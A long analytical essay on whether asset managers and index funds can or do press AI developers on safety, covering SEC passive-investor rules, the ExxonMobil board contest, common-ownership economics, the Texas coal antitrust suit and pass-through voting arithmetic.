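Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its expectations on responsible AI in August 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to be open about how they use it, be able to explain its results, and have strong risk management. Legal & General's investment arm set out similar expectations on governance, risk and transparency the same year. The stewardship business of Federated Hermes, a US manager, had published its own in 2019.

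The Big Three have been less specific about AI. BlackRock organises its engagement under five priorities: board quality, strategy and finances, executive incentives, climate and nature, and companies' effects on people. AI could come up under several of these, but none is specific to it. In the foreword to the 2026 review, the heads of BlackRock's stewardship team mention AI as a source of innovation and growth, and note that companies are working out how to turn technology investment into returns. Vanguard and State Street have generally treated AI as one of many risks that a board should oversee and explain to shareholders.

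Since 2025, the benchmark policy of the proxy adviser Glass Lewis has allowed it to recommend votes against directors whose poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. Harm to the public that did not affect the share price would not meet that test.

All these requests concern how a company supervises AI. A developer could meet them by assigning AI to a board committee, publishing principles and describing its risk process, without changing any model or release date. The requests can still be useful, because investors can later hold a company to what it has published. But meeting them is closer to making a commitment, like the promise in Heeb and Kölbel's experiment, than to producing a result, like the cleaner air around the power plants.

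Most of the documented results also concern published principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, coordinates a group of investors who ask technology companies to adopt and publish principles for ethical AI. Some companies have done so after hearing from the group. But AI became a leading public issue in the same years, and many companies that no investor had approached also published principles. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to say how many companies acted because of the investors' requests.

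No public case shows a leading developer delaying a model or adding a safety test because an asset manager asked. Such changes could have happened unreported, because a company that gives way in a private meeting has no reason to announce it, and the manager may stay quiet to keep its access. Sustainable Investor's *CA100+ Investors Must Raise the Bar on Engagement* describes a review by the campaign group ShareAction that found large differences in how much 60 members of the Climate Action 100+ coalition disclosed about their work with companies. A saver can look up how a fund voted at Amazon, but usually has to rely on the manager's own account of what it said to the company.

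### Whether anyone asked the savers

Asset managers wrote these expectations without polling savers on what they want from AI developers. At BlackRock, this follows from the firm's standard policies, which focus solely on clients' long-term financial interests. Those policies do not account for a saver's willingness to accept a slightly lower return for more safety testing.

Norway's fund has a better claim to represent the public. It belongs to the Norwegian state, and the finance ministry sets its mandate under parliament's supervision. Norwegians therefore influence it as citizens with one vote each, however much they have saved. But the fund's managers wrote its AI expectations without a public vote, and people in other countries have no say in them.

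An asset manager can engage with companies differently for different clients, as BlackRock does through its Climate and Decarbonization Stewardship programme. It votes and holds meetings under separate guidelines for funds and accounts with explicit climate goals, which held $208 billion of index shares in June 2026. Pass-through voting only lets savers redirect votes, whereas this programme also changes what BlackRock raises in meetings. Under an equivalent programme for AI, BlackRock could ask developers for outside testing on behalf of clients who had chosen that aim. It would have to be willing to offer such a programme, and the climate programme suggests that large institutions would have to ask for it first.

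A pension trustee does not have to wait for a new programme to find out what a manager is doing. Useful questions include:

- Which AI developers did you meet in the past year, and who attended?
- What did you ask each of them to change, and by when?
- What did they do, and how did you check?
- If they refused, would you vote against a director, and have you ever done so over AI?

A manager that can answer only the first of these is probably collecting information rather than trying to change anything.

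### How pressure can cost a manager its passive status

In the United States, an investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to report it. Investors can usually file Schedule 13G, a shorter and less demanding form, if they don't want to change or influence control of the company. Otherwise they have to file Schedule 13D, which is due within five business days and needs frequent updates. The Big Three own more than 5% of many large companies, so losing access to Schedule 13G would be a serious burden for them.

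Staff answers published by the SEC (2017) and last updated in November 2026 explain when talking to a company can make an investor ineligible to use the short form. Some subjects are enough by themselves, such as calling for the sale of the company or for the election of directors the company did not nominate. On other subjects, eligibility also depends on how the investor talks to the company. The investor can give its views and explain how they may affect its votes, but it may lose eligibility if it "exerts pressure on management to implement specific measures".

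The second part was new in February 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* explains that the previous guidance was easier on investors who pursued the same policy at all their companies instead of seeking a change of control at one. According to White & Case (2025), the staff had in mind pressure in which an investor says or implies that it will act against the company, for example by voting against its directors, unless it gets the change it wants. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) gives examples that include requests to change executive pay or to take specific action on a social or political policy.

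A manager that owns 8% of Microsoft can tell the company that it values outside testing of AI and considers it when voting. If it says it will withdraw its support for the chair of the relevant committee unless the company publishes the test results, it may have to file the longer Schedule 13D. A single sentence can make the difference, and SEC staff consider all the circumstances, so a cautious manager will avoid saying anything close to a threat.

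This affects the part of engagement that seems to work. In their campaign for women on boards, the Big Three told companies what they wanted and what would happen to directors who did not deliver it. A manager that ran a similar campaign on AI testing today would need legal advice first. Staff answers have no legal force, as the SEC acknowledges in its December guidance on voting, but a manager that ignored them would risk a dispute over its status at hundreds of companies.

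The rule has a reasonable justification. A firm that can swing board elections across the economy has power over companies, and the short form is meant for investors who don't use such power to control them. Other shareholders may want to know when someone with 8% of the votes is pressing a company to change. Managers who file the long form can still apply that pressure, but they must disclose it. The disclosure would also benefit savers, who would learn what their manager had asked for. In practice, however, managers have avoided applying pressure rather than file the long form.

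### The ExxonMobil contest

The best-known case of index managers voting against a board came in May 2021, when Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board. The fund had nominated its own candidates and argued that ExxonMobil needed a credible plan for moving away from fossil fuels. With so small a stake, it needed the votes of much larger shareholders to win. *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* (Prentice and Kerber, 2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed some of its candidates.

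Climate Action 100+ had supported the campaign. Hunter (2026), in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*, recounts that the coalition changed its rules in April 2021 so that it could flag director elections to members, then flagged the one at Exxon. Afterwards the head of Ceres, which helps run the coalition, wrote to BlackRock that its votes had "helped to change the course of history".

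The company itself changed less. In January 2022 Exxon announced that it aimed for net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which does not cover the fuel its customers burn. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large US oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon might have announced a weaker aim, or none, without the new directors, but it kept expanding in oil even after investors replaced a quarter of its board. Investors who hope to change an AI developer's core business should expect at least as much resistance.

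On 7 October 2026 the SEC published a report on the contest. The agency found no violations and brought no charges, but it expressed "serious concerns" about the conduct of some coalition members. The SEC uses this type of report to tell the market how it interprets the law. This one was the first in eight years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

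One of the two legal questions in the report is whether coalition members had become a "group". Investors who agree to act together must combine their holdings and file the long form if the total is above 5%. The agreement need not be written or even spoken. Hunter explains that if a coalition singles out an election and its members lobby each other about it and then vote the same way, that can be circumstantial evidence of an agreement. Investors who separately reach the same decision are not a group. BlackRock said when it joined that it would decide its own votes, but according to the report, such a statement protects an investor only if its behaviour matches.

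Joining a coalition may also affect whether a member can still use the short form for its own holdings. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) quotes the SEC's warning that joining an organisation that promotes dissident directors at a specific company could count against the member. The article also reports that pension funds in the coalition had pushed the asset managers to take tougher positions.

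That last detail complicates efforts to carry savers' views to companies. Pension funds invest on behalf of savers, and an obvious way to represent them is to press asset managers to be firmer. But under the report, members who press each other over how to vote in an election may be helping to create a group. A pension fund can still tell its own manager what it wants. The risk of forming a group arises when several investors coordinate their demands around a particular vote.

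A study by Morningstar, a research firm, gave reason to doubt that Climate Action 100+ members voted as a bloc. It found a wide range of approaches in their votes on 20 climate resolutions, according to InvestmentNews' *Climate Action 100+ signers colluding?* (2024). But coordination does make engagement more effective. Dimson, Karakaş and Li's *Coordinated Engagements* (2021) found that investors did better when one led the talks with a company and others supported it. The SEC has therefore made an effective method riskier, at least when the talks lead up to a vote.

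### How managers responded

BlackRock and Vanguard cut back their meetings with companies for a time after the February 2025 guidance. When BlackRock resumed them, it began each by saying that it was a passive investor. By that spring all three managers had also dropped their numerical targets for diversity on US boards, the subject of their most successful campaign. The guidance was only one cause. Conservative politicians had been attacking such targets for years, and Republican-led states were suing the three managers under antitrust law.

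Large asset managers had already left or reduced their role in climate coalitions. BlackRock joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020. In early 2024, it moved its participation to its non-US business, while State Street, JPMorgan and others left completely. Vanguard never joined, but it quit a separate climate alliance in 2022. BlackRock now stresses in its 2026 review that it does not act collectively with other shareholders when it votes.

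In September 2026, the SEC's staff eased the pressure slightly by saying that an investor does not lose the short form merely by joining company-requested discussions about upcoming votes. The law firm Cooley thinks the October report works against that easing, and Hunter expects meetings to become more guarded even when companies ask for them. Proxy advisers may be targeted next. A December 2025 executive order directed the SEC to examine whether their recommendations can turn clients into a group, and the agency is in court seeking voting data from ISS.

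Two other developments could weaken engagement further. The SEC's December guidance lets index managers agree with their funds not to vote, and a manager that doesn't vote can't back up its requests by voting against a company's management. Pass-through voting has a milder effect, because it leaves the manager with fewer votes. Gomtsian and Gosling describe a three-way trade-off between representing clients' preferences, using the manager's knowledge and concentrating investors' influence. They think separating votes from engagement does little harm where stewardship is not central to what a manager sells, as with a low-fee index fund. Pass-through voting has reduced managers' influence only slightly so far, because the largest managers still control most of their funds' votes.

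These reporting rules do not restrain an investor that owns 5% or less of a company and acts alone. Norway's fund typically owns between 1% and 2% of a large company, and most pension funds own far less. Any of them could tell Microsoft or Amazon that it will vote against a director unless the company publishes its outside test results, and could repeat this every year. The investors with the most detailed expectations on AI are therefore among the freest to enforce them, but they have far fewer votes than the managers that have stopped speaking up.

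## Whether owning every AI company gives investors a reason to restrain them

An index fund owns competing AI developers along with hundreds of other companies that AI could help or harm. If a developer rushes out a dangerous model, the fund's savers bear part of the losses, so they have a financial incentive to want more care than a founder whose wealth is in one company does. This incentive has little effect where founders control the developer, and the best-known evidence that common owners affect competition at all is a disputed study of airline fares. Asset managers who acted together on this incentive could also face an antitrust lawsuit like the one that Texas and other states brought over coal.

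### Who would pay for a reckless release

The argument has four premises: index investors bear the harm, they know they bear it, they can influence the people who run AI developers, and those people respond.

The saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $1,566 in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta and $8,434 in other companies. Suppose hurried releases raise the value of the four developers by 5%, which earns the saver $78. If they also lower the value of the other companies by 1%, perhaps because criminals use the models for cyberattacks, the saver loses $84 and would have been better off with slower releases. The 1% could be an expected loss, such as a one-in-fifty chance that the other companies lose half their value. A founder who owns little besides the developer's shares gains the 5% and loses almost nothing on other companies.

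Investors already reason this way about climate change. According to Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2024* (2025), more than 600 investors in the coalition press companies on emissions to reduce financial risk and maximise the long-term value of their assets.

For AI, the first premise is only partly true. The other companies in the fund include chipmakers and power companies that earn more when developers race each other. Harm to people who own no shares may never affect the fund's value. The asset manager that casts the votes also has its own business interests. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that a senior BlackRock executive cited a forecast of up to $10.3 trillion of investment in US data centres between 2025 and 2032 and called it a "generational" opportunity for the firm.

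The second premise, that owners know they bear the harm, is weaker still. A manager would have to estimate how one developer's release affects thousands of other companies. Economists have spent decades estimating the cost of climate change, but they have no comparable figures for AI. A manager could also sincerely believe that faster progress is good for the whole portfolio, in which case the same argument would favor hurrying developers along.

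Index funds also do not own every developer. OpenAI is still private, and S&P 500 funds do not yet hold Anthropic. If Alphabet and Microsoft slowed down and OpenAI did not, the companies in the funds would lose sales and the dangerous model might appear anyway. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) doubt that any company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. An investor who held equal stakes in all the developers would not mind which finished first, and could want them all to slow down together.

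### How much one developer should care about another

Economists measure a common owner's effect on a company with a profit weight. It is the value that company *f* places on an extra dollar of profit at company *g*, relative to an extra dollar of its own:

κ = Σ (γ_f × β_g) / Σ (γ_f × β_f)

For each investor, γ_f is their control over *f*, β_f is their share of *f*'s profits and β_g is their share of *g*'s profits. The sums run over all investors. A weight of 0 means that *f* ignores *g*'s profits, as in ordinary competition. A weight of 1 means that *f* values *g*'s profits as much as its own, as if the two were one company.

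In this example, two AI developers, *f* and *g*, have a common owner who receives 20% of the profits of each. The table shows the weight *f* places on *g*'s profits as control of *f* moves to a founder who receives 12% of *f*'s profits and none of *g*'s. The founder's control of 0.529 equals the share of votes that Alphabet's two founders held in 2026. All other investors are assumed to be too small to affect the result.

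| Who has control at *f* | Calculation | Weight on *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Common owner only | (1 × 0.20) / (1 × 0.20) | 1 |
| Common owner 0.1, founder 0.529 | (0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.529 × 0.12) | about 0.24 |
| Founder only | 0 / (1 × 0.12) | 0 |

Suppose *f* could launch a model early, earning an extra $100 million and costing *g* $150 million in lost sales. With a weight of 1 on *g*'s loss, the launch is worth 100 − 150, or −$50 million, so *f* waits. With a weight of 0.24, it is worth 100 − 36, or $64 million, so *f* goes ahead. The same calculation works for harm outside the industry if *g* is a bank or a hospital company instead of a rival developer.

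The middle row assumes that control is proportional to votes, as this research usually does. That overstates the common owner's influence at Meta, where a founder with 52.9% of the voting power wins every vote, so a weight of zero is more realistic. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so the weight there should be much closer to 1.

Two companies can also place different weights on each other. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium industry, gives an example in which two investors each own half of one refiner and one of them also owns all of a competing refiner. The first refiner places a weight of 1 on the second, and the second places a weight of one half on the first. A weight can exceed 1 when the investors who control a company own more of its rival than of the company itself.

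In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) calculated these weights for large US companies. The average rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017, mainly because investors diversified and index funds grew. *Common Ownership Around the World* (2026), which reproduces their chart, adds that researchers know almost nothing about the pattern in other countries. The weights come from ownership records, so they show what companies would do if they followed their shareholders' combined interests, but not whether companies actually do so.

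### The dispute over airline fares

In the best-known test, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu studied US airlines using data from 2001 to 2014. They chose airlines because each route is a separate market with its own fares and competitors, so they could compare changes in ownership and fares on different routes at the same time.

They measured common ownership by multiplying the market shares of each pair of competing airlines by the weight each put on the other's profits, and adding up the results. Regulators use the same scale for market concentration, with a monopoly scoring 10,000 and two airlines that split a route equally scoring 5,000. If each of those two airlines also values the other's profits as much as its own, a weight of 1, common ownership adds another 5,000, bringing the route to the monopoly score. By 2014, common ownership was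 adding about 2,000 points to the average route, weighted by passengers. Under the US merger guidelines of the time, regulators presumed that a merger adding more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market would increase market power.

Azar and colleagues estimated that airline fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, which makes it less likely that investors were simply buying airlines they expected to become popular.

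A second test used the 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a large asset manager, by BlackRock, another large asset manager. The deal combined the two firms' airline shares, which raised common ownership more on some routes than on others. Airlines were a tiny part of both portfolios, so expected fares are unlikely to have motivated the purchase. The test implied that common ownership made fares 10% to 12% higher, and that the deal itself raised them by about half a percent.

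Critics focus on the market shares in the measure, because when a new airline enters a route, market shares change and fares usually fall, whoever owns the airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) concluded in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* that the measure's link with fares came from market shares and not from ownership or control. They also questioned how the original study treated bankrupt airlines, whose shareholders lose control. Azar and colleagues had found similar results after dropping the periods when a major airline was bankrupt, and Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022) answered the critics in *A Refutation*. Tecu (2021), reviewing seven years of debate in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, still describes the original study as potentially the first evidence that common ownership reduces competition.

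A later result weakens the case that index funds will restrain AI developers. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* finds that airline fares were lower where the Big Three owned more, and higher where other common owners did. An investor who owns the whole economy also owns the companies that buy plane tickets, which gain when fares fall. José Azar and the economist Xavier Vives, writing for VoxEU, argue that earlier studies missed this effect because they covered only ownership within one industry. An index fund likewise owns thousands of companies that buy AI services, so it may benefit from getting cheap, capable models as soon as possible, unless the danger to those companies outweighs the benefit.

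Studies of other industries have not settled whether common ownership weakens competition. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson tested the theory on breakfast cereal, another industry with large common owners, and found that prices fitted ordinary competition better. An effect in one industry may be absent in another, so it is risky to assume that AI developers already compete less because index funds own them.

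### How managers might respond without being told

Azar and colleagues suggest that common owners such as BlackRock need only fail to demand tougher competition between airlines, which lets executives enjoy a "quiet life" with high profit margins. The owners would not have to tell any airline to raise its fares. An investor who owns shares in all the airlines has no reason to push executives to win customers from rivals, as a hedge fund with a large stake in one airline would.

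Executive pay offers a more specific explanation. An executive whose bonus depends heavily on the company's profits has a strong reason to cut costs and take business from competitors. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz, 2023) found that executives' rewards depended less on their company's performance where common ownership was greater. Shareholders vote on pay and can approve a weak link between pay and performance without discussing prices or product launches.

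In principle, weaker incentives could also make an AI executive less eager to release a model before a rival does. But they reduce effort in general, so the executive might put less work into testing too. The explanation fits professional managers, like those at Microsoft, better than founders like Zuckerberg, whose fortune depends on his 13% of Meta whatever bonus the board sets.

Some research supports the idea that competition makes AI development less safe. The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a model of companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence. Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reports that incentives, market structure and public policy may decide whether developers put speed or safety first, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that competition can push them towards speed.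 If common ownership weakened the race, it might give developers more time for testing. But it might only raise prices, since investors would profit when developers stopped undercutting each other, whether or not the models were safe.

The closest evidence on technology is about companies that use automation. According to ProMarket, Joseph Emmens and colleagues found that when companies competing for the same workers share investors, they innovate more to automate tasks and hire more slowly. In this case, common ownership works against savers who worry about AI's effect on jobs. None of these studies measures how common ownership affects the testing or release of AI models, so the argument that it encourages care in either rests on theory.

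### When restraint looks like collusion

If Google and Microsoft agreed to wait 90 days before releasing their next models, they could spend the time on safety tests. Their customers would also wait 90 days for better products and might pay more for the old ones. Two companies that only wanted higher profits could make the same agreement and say it was for safety testing. Under US antitrust law, the legality of an agreement depends mainly on its effect on competition, so the companies' good intentions would be a weak defence. The same concern arises if the companies' shared owners organise the delay.

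The suit over coal is the leading test of how this applies to the Big Three. Texas and ten other states filed it in November 2024, and two more joined later. They accuse BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output, which raised energy prices. They rely mainly on two laws:

- Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars investors from buying or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts people who hold shares purely as an investment. The complaint, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024) excerpts, points out that each manager owned substantial stakes in every significant listed US coal producer.
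- Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars agreements that restrain trade. The states say the three managers agreed to press the coal companies together, and cite their membership of climate coalitions as evidence.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice filed a statement supporting the states on several points of law. It was their first formal statement in a federal court on what common shareholdings mean for antitrust, according to the Justice Department's announcement, reproduced by the law firm Mintz (2026). The FTC says that asset managers can be liable when they use stakes in several competitors for anticompetitive goals, and that a public, industry-wide initiative can break the law even if its members cite social concerns to justify it. The agencies also argued that the exemption for passive investors did not cover the alleged conduct, according to Baker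 McKenzie's *FTC and DOJ File Joint Statement of Interest*.

The judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024). The judge cited the managers' public climate commitments and their votes against directors whose companies disclosed too little about climate risk as signs of pressure on the coal companies. The judge also cited the managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign that they had agreed with each other. An ethical aim that several managers share can therefore be used as evidence against them.

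The judge was not convinced that the states would win, conceding that they have no direct evidence of a conspiracy and calling the question "a close call" (ESG Today). Coal output may have been falling anyway, and in a September 2025 filing BlackRock denied causing any of the decline (S&P Global, 2025). Florian Ederer, an economist who co-wrote the pay study, told S&P Global that the states would win easily if they found clear agreements between the managers and the coal companies. Otherwise they would have to separate the managers' influence from everything else happening in the coal market, which he thinks would be very difficult.

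*Climate Control*, a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority, calls the investors a "climate cartel". House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) reply that the investors were trying to protect the long-term value of their portfolios, which is the careful-owner argument. Both descriptions could be accurate, because investors who agree to cut an industry's output may do so to protect the rest of what they own. Climate Action 100+ tries to avoid the problem by requiring members to decide independently, and its *Progress Update 2025* (2026) states that it does not seek collective decisions about voting. Even so, BlackRock and State Street had been wary of joining, partly because of antitrust concerns, according to a congressional report that Almazora cites.

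Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied any wrongdoing (Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026). BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. In March they asked the judge to throw out much of it, arguing that claims based on electricity buyers are too far removed from coal (Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* lists the filings). The states opposed this request in April, the latest step recorded in the Climate Litigation Database. No court has yet decided whether the managers broke the law.

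For AI, the antitrust risk depends largely on who asks for what. A manager that writes to Microsoft on its own about outside testing bears little resemblance to the managers in the coal case. The risk grows if several managers press competing developers for the same thing, and it is greatest if they ask for delays or smaller training runs, which reduce what customers can buy. Asking only for disclosure is safer but does not remove the risk. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that the court relied partly on the managers' similar votes on disclosure. A government can require every developer to wait without creating this problem, because companies that obey a common rule have not agreed to compete less.

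### Why an interest in restraint is not an opinion

Even if every premise held and the law allowed it, a manager acting on the careful-owner argument would be protecting savers' money, and savers' opinions about AI could call for something quite different. A fund can lose no more than everything it owns, so even the worst outcome is a limited financial loss. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of destroying everything in the fund, and humanity along with it. For the saver with $10,000, the expected loss is $100. If the release also raises the value of the four AI developers by 7%, the saver gains $110. The release is worth the risk financially, but few savers would probably agree to it.

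A saver might also want less restraint than would best protect the portfolio, accepting some danger to it in order to get powerful medical models as soon as possible. On other questions, such as sales to an army, the effect on the fund could be close to zero even if savers feel strongly.

A manager could follow this argument without consulting anyone. If savers changed their minds about AI but expected returns stayed the same, the manager would ask developers for the same things, so those requests would not be a channel for savers' views. The result might still be good for the public, as an insurer's safety rules can be good for people who never chose them.

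Vanguard's settlement requires its stewardship team, for five years, to vote and engage solely to seek the best long-term returns for investors in each fund. The settlement also requires Vanguard to make commercially reasonable efforts to offer investors a choice of voting policy and to encourage them to use it. A Vanguard investor who wants an AI developer to be more careful than the fund's returns require can therefore express that view only by choosing a voting policy, which few investors do.

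## Following one opinion to a vote, and what reforms would change

Suppose most savers want Microsoft to publish independent safety tests before each major model release, and a shareholder proposal asks for this. If savers at a manager with 9% of the votes used pass-through voting at the rate measured in Vanguard's funds, they would move about one in 2,000 of Microsoft's votes towards the proposal. If every saver chose from the same menu, they would move about one in 60. Polls and randomly chosen assemblies could move far more because they don't need millions of people to reply, but they have so far been tried at pension funds rather than large index managers.

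### One proposal at Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The proposal reaches the ballot, the board opposes it, and every shareholder votes.
- The manager's own policy is to vote against it.
- Glass Lewis ESG is the only policy on the menu that supports it.
- Savers behave like those in eight Vanguard funds in 2025. The ESG policy covered 0.53% of all the money in those funds and 18% of the money whose owners had made a choice.

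The votes that move from "against" to "for" are then:

manager's share of the votes × share of its funds' money under the ESG policy

For a manager with 9% of the votes, that is 9% × 0.53%, or 0.05% of all votes. If everyone chose a policy and 18% of the money went to this one, the share would be 9% × 18%, or 1.6%. Even then, the proposal would pass only if it already had about 48.4% support.

The table repeats the calculation for three managers that together own 20%, and for two companies where founders have extra votes. At Meta, 9% of the shares carry about 4.1% of the votes. For Anthropic, the percentages are of the Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the vote. Index funds will probably take some time to build stakes that large.

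| Company | Managers' stake | Their votes | Moved at measured uptake | Moved if everyone chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9% | 9% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| | 20% | 20% | 0.11% | 3.6% |
| Meta | 9% | 4.1% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| | 20% | 9.0% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| Anthropic | 9% | 4.5% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| | 20% | 10.0% | 0.05% | 1.8% |

At Microsoft, 3.6% of the votes could decide a close result. At Meta and Anthropic, none of the percentages in the last column is large enough to change the result as long as the founders vote together against the proposal.

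Suppose savers with 70% of the money want the tests. If the manager with 9% of Microsoft's votes matched savers' views exactly, 6.3% of the company's votes would change. But only about 2.8% of the money takes part, which reduces this to 0.18% even if every participant can vote exactly as they wish. Having to choose from a general menu reduces it further, to 0.05%. Low participation therefore weakens savers' influence far more than the menu's poor fit does. A perfect menu would multiply today's effect by almost four, while full participation with today's menu would multiply it by 34.

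The safety proposal would not pass even if three managers with 20% of the votes matched their savers' views perfectly. If it started at 27.5%, the support for the most popular AI-related request at Microsoft in 2025, this change would add 14 points and bring it to 41.5%. *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) puts the Big Three's share of the votes cast at the median S&P 500 company higher, at about 29%. Using that figure, support would reach 47.8%, so the proposal would still need more votes from other investors.

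### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time for the 9% manager at Microsoft.

| Change | Measured uptake | Everyone chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| The ESG policy backs only half of such proposals | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| A quarter of all shares go unvoted, none of them the manager's | 0.06% | 2.2% |
| Savers choose like those in Vanguard's ESG fund | 0.36% | 7.2% |
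| The manager already supports the proposal | −0.12% | −4.2% |

The second row is realistic, because Glass Lewis ESG voted differently from Vanguard on only 48 of 100 social proposals. The fourth row uses figures from Brav and colleagues for Vanguard's ESG fund, where the ESG policy had 80% of the money whose owners made a choice. If a public campaign persuaded ordinary savers to choose in the same way, the menu would convey much more of their opinion on AI, although their votes would also go against many auditors.

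The sign changes in the last row because, when the manager supports the tests, savers who choose the board-aligned or Egan-Jones policy take votes away from the proposal. Those two policies had 47% of participants' money. A saver who wants the tests would then be better off if other savers kept the default. The manager's decision is also worth 9% of the votes, more than any result in the table, so persuading the stewardship team could achieve more than recruiting savers one by one.

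### What full participation would have changed in 2025

Brav and colleagues did a similar calculation with real votes. They took the 132 votes in the 2025 season that ended with between 40% and 60% support, and assumed that every investor in every Vanguard fund chose a policy in the same proportions as the participants had. Fourteen results would have changed:

- Shareholders would have rejected five pay packages that they approved.
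- Two directors who lost would have won.
- Six shareholder proposals would have passed instead of failing. Four would have made it easier to call a special meeting, one concerned simple majority voting, and one asked for an independent chair.
- One management proposal on special meetings would have failed.

None of the 14 votes was on a social question, and none was at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. The vote at eBay helps explain why governance proposals benefited. A proposal there to make special meetings easier to call got 49.0% support. Vanguard, which had about 15% of the votes cast, opposed it. Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis ESG both supported it, so about 41% of Vanguard's votes would have switched, raising support to 55.2%. On social proposals, Egan-Jones nearly always agrees with Vanguard, so only the 18% of Vanguard's votes under the Glass Lewis ESG policy would switch. That would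 have added 2.7 points at eBay, and a gain of that size would rarely matter to an AI proposal that starts below 28%.

If all of a fund manager's investors took part in pass-through voting, the manager's votes would be split, which would weaken whichever side the manager had supported. This can hurt shareholders who challenge a board. In 2024 two governance proposals at Tesla passed with about 53% of the vote, and Vanguard supported both. Brav and colleagues calculate that both would have ended just below 50% if all of Vanguard's investors had made the same choices as that year's participants.

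The simulation helps show which kinds of vote could change, but the number 14 depends on the doubtful assumption that people who have not chosen a policy would choose the same way as those who have. They may be happier with Vanguard's policy than the people who have already chosen, so more of them might pick it if they had to choose, and fewer results would change.

### The same calculation for each reform

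The next table shows how many percentage points each reform would add to support for the safety proposal at Microsoft. The assumptions are the same as before: the manager holds 9% of the votes and opposes the proposal by default, savers with 70% of the money favour it, and support before the reform is 27.5%.

| Reform | Points added |
|---|---|
| None (today's menu and uptake) | 0.05 |
| A policy that matches savers' views on AI, at today's uptake | 0.18 |
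| Delegation to a chosen organisation, used by savers with 20% of the money | 1.3 |
| The fund copies the savers who chose from today's menu | 1.6 |
| The fund copies other shareholders | 2.7 |
| Software that is right 85% of the time, at today's uptake | 0.16 |
| The same software, voting for every saver by default | 5.8 |
| A poll of savers, with the fund's votes split to match | 6.3 |
| An assembly that decides all the fund's votes | 9 or 0 |

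**Better menus** would translate savers' opinions into votes more accurately. An AI policy would cost a manager little beyond another adviser's fee, and savers who care about AI could find it by name. But individual investors' opinions don't fit into a few types. Brav and colleagues cite research by Robert Jackson and Jonathon Zytnick in which investors' general attitude to management explained 56% of the variation in their votes, and the next most important factor only 14.4%. A short menu will therefore always leave out many of the differences between investors, and a better one would not help savers who never open it.

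**Mandatory mirroring** comes in two forms. In the one that White House officials considered, according to Gomtsian and Gosling, the fund casts its remaining votes in the same proportions as the savers who choose. This would be cheap to run and would make up for the loss from asking savers, but it would be easy to capture. If savers with 2.8% of the money have chosen, a campaign that signs up savers with another 3% controls more than half of the fund's votes. Brav and colleagues also expect people who opt in to have more extreme views than the typical investor.

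If the fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders, support for the proposal rises by 2.7 points without any saver being asked for an opinion. Those shareholders cast the other 91% of the votes and supplied all 27.5 points of support before the change, so about 30% of their votes were in favour. The proposal gains more from this reform than from full participation in today's menu, which is a reason not to judge a reform only by how much it helps one proposal.

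**Delegation** to a union, church or charity could improve both how savers are asked for their opinions and how those opinions are translated into votes. Persico and Ravina argue that a workable system must make it easy to add new options, present them clearly to savers and let savers choose quickly. They think delegation does all three, because people find it easier to judge a person or organisation than a set of voting rules. Organisations would also have a reason to collect votes.

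Someone has to pay for those campaigns, however. Brav and colleagues doubt that a group such as Greenpeace could write guidelines for every issue companies face, and fear that billionaires and hedge funds would spend the most to win savers over. They also worry about savers handing votes to popular podcast hosts. If a few AI executives became trusted delegates, savers who wanted more caution could be outvoted by other savers.

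**Software that votes for each saver** could, in principle, handle thousands of proposals without the saver having to read any of them. The Living Library describes a proposal to train AI representatives on individual shareholders' preferences. Over time, these representatives might predict how each shareholder would vote if they had much more time and knowledge.

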